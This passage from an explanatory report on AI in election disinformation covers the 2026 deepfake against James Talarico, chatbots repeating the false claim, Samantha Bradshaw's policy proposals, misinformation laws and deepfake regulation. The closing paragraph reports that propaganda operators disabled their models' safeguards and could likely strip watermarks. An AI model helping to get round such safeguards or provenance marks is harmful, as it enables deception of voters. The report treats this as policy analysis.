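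Before each story appeared, almost no posts about Zelenskyy contained its keyword. In the following week, an average of about 8% did. Linvill said any marketing company would be proud of that figure. He also argued that such campaigns can affect policy without changing anyone's mind, because politicians may mistake what people are talking about for what they believe.

Keyword counts can include posts that mock or correct a story, since those posts also contain words like "Cartier". The team chose well-documented stories, which may have spread further than most. The 8% is a result for the whole campaign, in which influencers did much of the spreading, and AI's contribution is unknown. DC Weekly's story about Zelenskyy's yachts, for example, might have spread just as far from a site that copied its news by hand.

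### The 2026 midterms

Storm-1516 used nearly the same tactic in two US elections. In October 2024 it released a deepfake of a former student accusing Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, of abuse. Communications Security Establishment Canada found that the claim attracted significant attention only after influential American commentators took it up.

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a similar video accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate. The man in it claimed to be a former student of Talarico's, but the real former student said that he was not that man, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). Jessica Brandt reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that more than 850,000 people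 viewed the video on its first day, before X suspended the account. Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516.

By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. So AI helped spread this story as well as produce it, a question Bradshaw had left open in 2023.

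Brandt attributed the errors to a "data void", the period after a new claim appears when chatbots can find little reliable reporting on it. It is unclear whether Storm-1516 targeted chatbots deliberately or influenced their answers by chance. No one knows how many people saw the false answers or believed them.

Chatbots did much better with older falsehoods. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported Brennan Center tests in which chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracies, such as rigged voting machines. Plenty of rebuttals to those already exist online. Chatbots were also fairly reliable on voting rules. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reported that most answers about when, where and how to vote were right 92 to 95% of the time, though less often in Spanish.

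Few people deliberately asked chatbots about the election. Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. AI search summaries reach more people because they appear above ordinary results. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an article by China's state news agency Xinhua, cites a political consultants' survey in which about two in five voters had received election details from these summaries.

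Trusted news outlets, like chatbots, can pass on propaganda. Ahmed also described an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. OpenAI detected and stopped the effort, but some outlets published the stories. Simon and Altay had argued that AI content from untrusted sources would have little influence, because most people rely on a few sources they trust. Their argument is weaker if those trusted sources repeat the content.

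Open use of AI grew as well. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million in the 2026 campaign, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, Xinhua reported. Talarico was again a target, this time of AI-generated ads in which a conservative nonprofit skewed his words and positions, as Tuquero (2026) described in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims*. 2024 was therefore a poor guide to AI's use in advertising in 2026. But these figures measure spending, and the field experiments suggest that even expensive ads change few votes.

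Defences against influence operations had also changed since 2024. Brookie partly credited resilient institutions for AI's limited effect that year, and he called the US government's response to influence operations in 2024 the most aggressive in its history. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that, before the midterms, officials and others described weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry. Voters are probably no easier to persuade than in 2024, but a false story may now have more time to spread before anyone responds. No study estimating AI's effect on the 2026 vote had been found by early December.

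## The policies Bradshaw supports

In the September 2023 podcast, the host asked Bradshaw which five policies she would like the United States to adopt against disinformation. She answered several minutes before the host brought up AI, so her list concerns disinformation in general. According to American University's transcript, she wanted:

1. rules that give scholars, journalists and activists more access to the data platform companies hold;
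2. better reporting tools and support for people who face harassment online;
3. more human moderators, with better protection at work;
4. new ways to fund journalism, so that it reaches people who can't get past a paywall;
5. less addictive platforms, in place of outright bans like those some states had introduced against TikTok.

She covered all five in about five minutes, without budgets or draft rules.

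### Why removing posts is not enough

Bradshaw thinks platforms have concentrated too much on individual posts. After a company deletes a false post, it still makes money by holding people's attention, its algorithm still favours whatever does that, and campaigners can still target people by their identity and beliefs. These conditions help the next false post spread too.

She also criticised platform policies that apply only around elections, because disinformation campaigns start earlier. The site DC Weekly, for example, built up its resemblance to an American newspaper over much of 2023, a year before the presidential election, and a policy covering only the last three months would have missed this. Even so, Bradshaw objected when companies began dropping their election policies, since a narrow policy was better than none.

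Her call for more moderators is compatible with this, even though moderators mostly judge posts, because platforms will need moderation for as long as their business model stays as it is. She described platforms that had too few moderators to begin with, many of them overworked, and that were especially short of people who knew the languages and politics of countries outside the English-speaking world.

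Redesigning the platforms is the most ambitious of the five proposals and the one for which she gave the least evidence. She cited research on the benefits of social media for young people as a reason not to ban it, but no evidence that a less addictive platform would carry less disinformation. A redesign might not help much with the heaviest consumers of misinformation, who tend to seek it out, as Simon and Altay argued.

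### What the proposals could do about AI

Access to data would help most with the loss of copypasta. In the example of the 200 fake accounts, outside researchers could use the platform's records to see when each account was created and to check whether the company had removed the right ones.

More moderators would be more useful for reviewing doubtful cases, such as the three real residents whom the automated check wrongly caught, than for handling the volume of posts. One operator with a language model can produce posts faster than any team can read them.

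Better protection against harassment could help candidates targeted by sexual deepfakes. Congress has since addressed part of this with the Take It Down Act, which targets intimate images published without consent. The act took effect in May 2026, though advocates complain that platforms remove such images inconsistently, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026).

Funding for journalism could help fill the data voids that led chatbots to repeat the false accusation against James Talarico. Local reporters could then publish corrections for chatbots to cite, though they would still have to do so within hours.

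A redesigned feed could stop recommending some of the cheap, emotional material that AI produces, but it would not affect false answers from chatbots or rumours in private messages. None of the five proposals would raise the cost of producing propaganda, the issue Bradshaw puts first when she talks about AI.

### Data access and moderation since 2023

The European Union has gone furthest towards Bradshaw's first proposal. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers access to public material, such as posts and view counts. Since 29 October 2025, researchers can also apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data. To qualify, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and study risks to the EU, including risks to elections.

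The second route could in principle cover the account records that expose coordination. But it excludes journalists and activists without research posts, and Bradshaw wanted access for them too. Companies have been slow to open even their public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such data too hard to obtain. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

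Bradshaw asked for an American law, though. US senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2021 and again in 2023, but neither version passed. Access for many American researchers then got worse. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which they had used to track how posts spread, and opened its replacement to a narrower group.

Platforms have moved away from her third proposal. The European Commission found that X cut its moderation team by almost 20% between its reports of October 2023 and spring 2024, and reduced the number of EU languages it covered from 11 to seven. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and stop searching automatically for less serious violations of its rules. NOTUS's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere, and Many Campaigns Aren’t Prepared* reports that most platforms have made moderation a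 lower priority. These examples don't cover the whole industry, and ending fact-checks is different from dismissing moderators, but they suggest that the retreat Bradshaw complained about in 2023 continued.

### Her research on "fake news" laws

Bradshaw's caution about policing content also comes from studying how governments use that power. In July 2023 she and Gabrielle Lim published a report on press freedom for the Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA) in Washington. They started from existing databases of government responses to misinformation, then searched news articles, research reports and legislative proposals covering 178 countries and territories, using terms such as "fake news" and "false information".

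They found 105 laws that governments in 78 countries adopted between 2011 and 2022. Governments adopted 14 of them from 2011 to 2015 and 91 from 2016 to 2022, including 36 in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

The number of laws does not measure repression. Bradshaw and Lim included a 2016 US law on countering foreign propaganda and a Ugandan data protection law, and they stressed that some of the laws do no harm to the press. They left out countries that rely on older laws, such as Iran, which jails journalists for false news under long-standing defamation laws.

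Bradshaw, Lim and Haque (2025), in *The Global Spread of Misinformation Laws*, extended the count back to 2010 and reached 80 countries. They also sorted the laws' provisions by type of government. (An electoral autocracy holds elections that are not free and fair, and one law can contain several provisions.)

| Provision | Liberal democracies | Electoral democracies | Electoral autocracies | Closed autocracies | Total |
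|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | 5 | 16 | 29 | 16 | 66 |
| Fines | 2 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 66 |
| Removing or correcting content | 1 | 3 | 18 | 10 | 32 |
| Administrative rules | 2 | 3 | 11 | 6 | 22 |

Prison and fines account for 132 of the 186 provisions. In liberal democracies, these penalties tend to apply to social media executives or to people who knowingly interfere in politics for a foreign government. Autocracies often aim them at individuals and journalists. Administrative rules are the rarest category. They include requirements for platforms to be more transparent, but also press licensing.

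Vague definitions are dangerous because they let the government decide what is false. A reporter who exposes corruption can then be prosecuted for an accurate story. Malaysia's prime minister Najib Razak repeatedly dismissed corruption allegations as "fake news", and in 2018 his government passed an Anti-Fake News Act. The opposition called the law a cover-up, won that year's election and later repealed it. In Singapore any minister can declare a statement false and order a correction before a court considers whether it was true.

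Bradshaw and Lim cite figures from the Committee to Protect Journalists, which recorded 22 journalists in prison on false-news charges between 2011 and 2015 and 225 between 2016 and 2022. The new laws probably contributed, but the figures can't show how much, because governments were also using older laws. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI, 2024) reached a similar judgement from a separate set of 32 laws, finding that their wording did little to protect factual news and often gave governments an opening to control the press.

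To explain why so many governments acted around the same time, Bradshaw and colleagues reviewed 57 studies and coded the explanations in them. Revelations about harm on platforms appeared in 26 studies, governments' desire to control information in 25, politicians and media popularising the phrase "fake news" in 15, and Western influence in 9. These counts don't measure how much each factor mattered.

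Western disinformation laws can influence legislation elsewhere. Kyrgyzstan cited British, French and German measures when it passed its own law on "manipulating information". Denmark allows up to 12 years in prison for spreading disinformation that helps a foreign state influence public opinion. A democracy with independent courts may be able to tolerate such a broad rule, but a government without them can copy the wording and cite the original law as justification.

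Bradshaw supports some regulation. The CIMA report favours laws that make platforms more transparent or pay for media literacy. It also recommends legal help for journalists facing charges, a public record of such cases, and addressing misinformation through schools and election planning as well as security agencies.

### Deception that involves no posts

Some deception never passes through a social media feed. Bradshaw and DeNardis (2024) argue in *Technical infrastructure as a hidden terrain of disinformation* that the more consequential kinds target the systems underneath the internet. These systems include the Domain Name System, which converts a web address into the number that computers use to find a site, and the digital certificates used to verify a site's identity.

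An attacker who corrupts technical infrastructure could send people who type in their election office's address to a copy of its site with the wrong voting hours. Moderators would have no post to remove, and fact-checkers might never see the page. American University's *Samantha Bradshaw, Technical infrastructure as a hidden terrain of disinformation* calls this largely a cybersecurity problem. Bradshaw announced the article on Bluesky on 14 November 2024, five days before she called AI threats overhyped, and likewise said it moved the focus from moderating content to strengthening security.

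### Rules written for AI

Bradshaw has said much less about rules specific to AI. According to PolCommTech's transcript of the April 2023 panel, she asked who is responsible for dealing with AI-assisted campaigns, when they should step in, and whether to label the content or the accounts. She called these unanswered questions, and she is not known to have answered them since. Another panellist, the law professor Suzie Dunn, mentioned a Californian restriction on deepfakes in the 60 days before an election, but Bradshaw did not comment on it. She has made no known statement on the later state laws or the EU's labelling rules.

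Bradshaw said that the people who design AI tend to be white male engineers in Silicon Valley, while the systems affect very different people around the world. To reduce bias in these systems, she supported hiring more women and Black engineers and giving them real influence within the companies, since hiring alone would not be enough. This might lead a company to notice sooner that its chatbot gives worse voting information in Spanish, for instance, but it would not restrain propagandists.

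The best argument for AI-specific laws is that Bradshaw's proposals would work slowly. Public Citizen's *Tracker* of state legislation warns that a deepfake could appear hours before an election, too late for anyone to debunk it. Her proposals to fund journalism and redesign platforms would take years, and research based on platform data usually comes out after the vote.

By the summer of 2026, 31 states had enacted laws on election deepfakes, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Axios counted 29 in effect, because courts had permanently blocked the laws in California and Hawaii. Most of these states require a disclosure on AI-made campaign material. A few, including Texas, Minnesota and Maryland, ban deceptive deepfakes even if they carry a disclosure.

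The laws have done badly in court because the US First Amendment strongly protects political speech. In October 2024, a federal judge provisionally blocked a California law against knowingly distributing deceptive AI election content. In August 2025, a court struck down a second California law, which required platforms to block such content, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. X is challenging Minnesota's ban, and the state's attorney general wants a judge to dismiss the case, arguing that X has not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

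In September 2026 a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing its AI campaign ad law against Dan Bartel, a former legislator, and a political committee whose advertising he coordinates. Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that the order covers only them, so the law still applies to everyone else. But the judge found that the law's restrictions probably violate the First Amendment, according to Ibrahim (2026) in *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*, and other advertisers could make the same argument.

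Two criticisms that Bradshaw made of other things also apply to these laws. Most of the laws with a time limit cover only the 90 days before an election, and Texas's covers only 30. The laws also regulate content. But a law against faking a candidate's words is far narrower than a law against false news, such as Malaysia's, and many of the state laws exempt satire and news organisations.

Narrow laws miss a lot, however. Many cover only deepfakes that falsely show a candidate saying or doing something. The Talarico video showed a false accuser, so a law worded that way might not apply. Such laws also don't cover 200 reworded text posts, and a state prosecutor can do little to a Russian operation. The R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) questions whether such laws are needed at all, because there was little evidence that AI had affected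 the 2024 campaign as much as people feared.

Labels are easier to defend in court than bans, but it is not clear that they work. In testimony to Vermont legislators, Kuckuk (2025), of the National Conference of State Legislatures, said that research had found small effects and that a label may hurt the campaign that uses it. Julie Sweet, of the American Association of Political Consultants, told NOTUS that responsible campaigns label their material and "nefarious actors just aren't". If both are right, any harm from labelling falls mainly on honest campaigns.

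The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that make generative AI software to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that other software can detect. People who publish a deepfake must say that it is artificial, with lighter rules for obvious satire and art. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for these rules, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed more time for generators already on the market.

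If the software itself adds a mark, platforms could check for it automatically, even when a campaign is dishonest. But this only works if the operator uses software that adds the mark. Most of the operators that Frenkel and colleagues described had already switched off their models' safeguards, and could probably remove the mark too.
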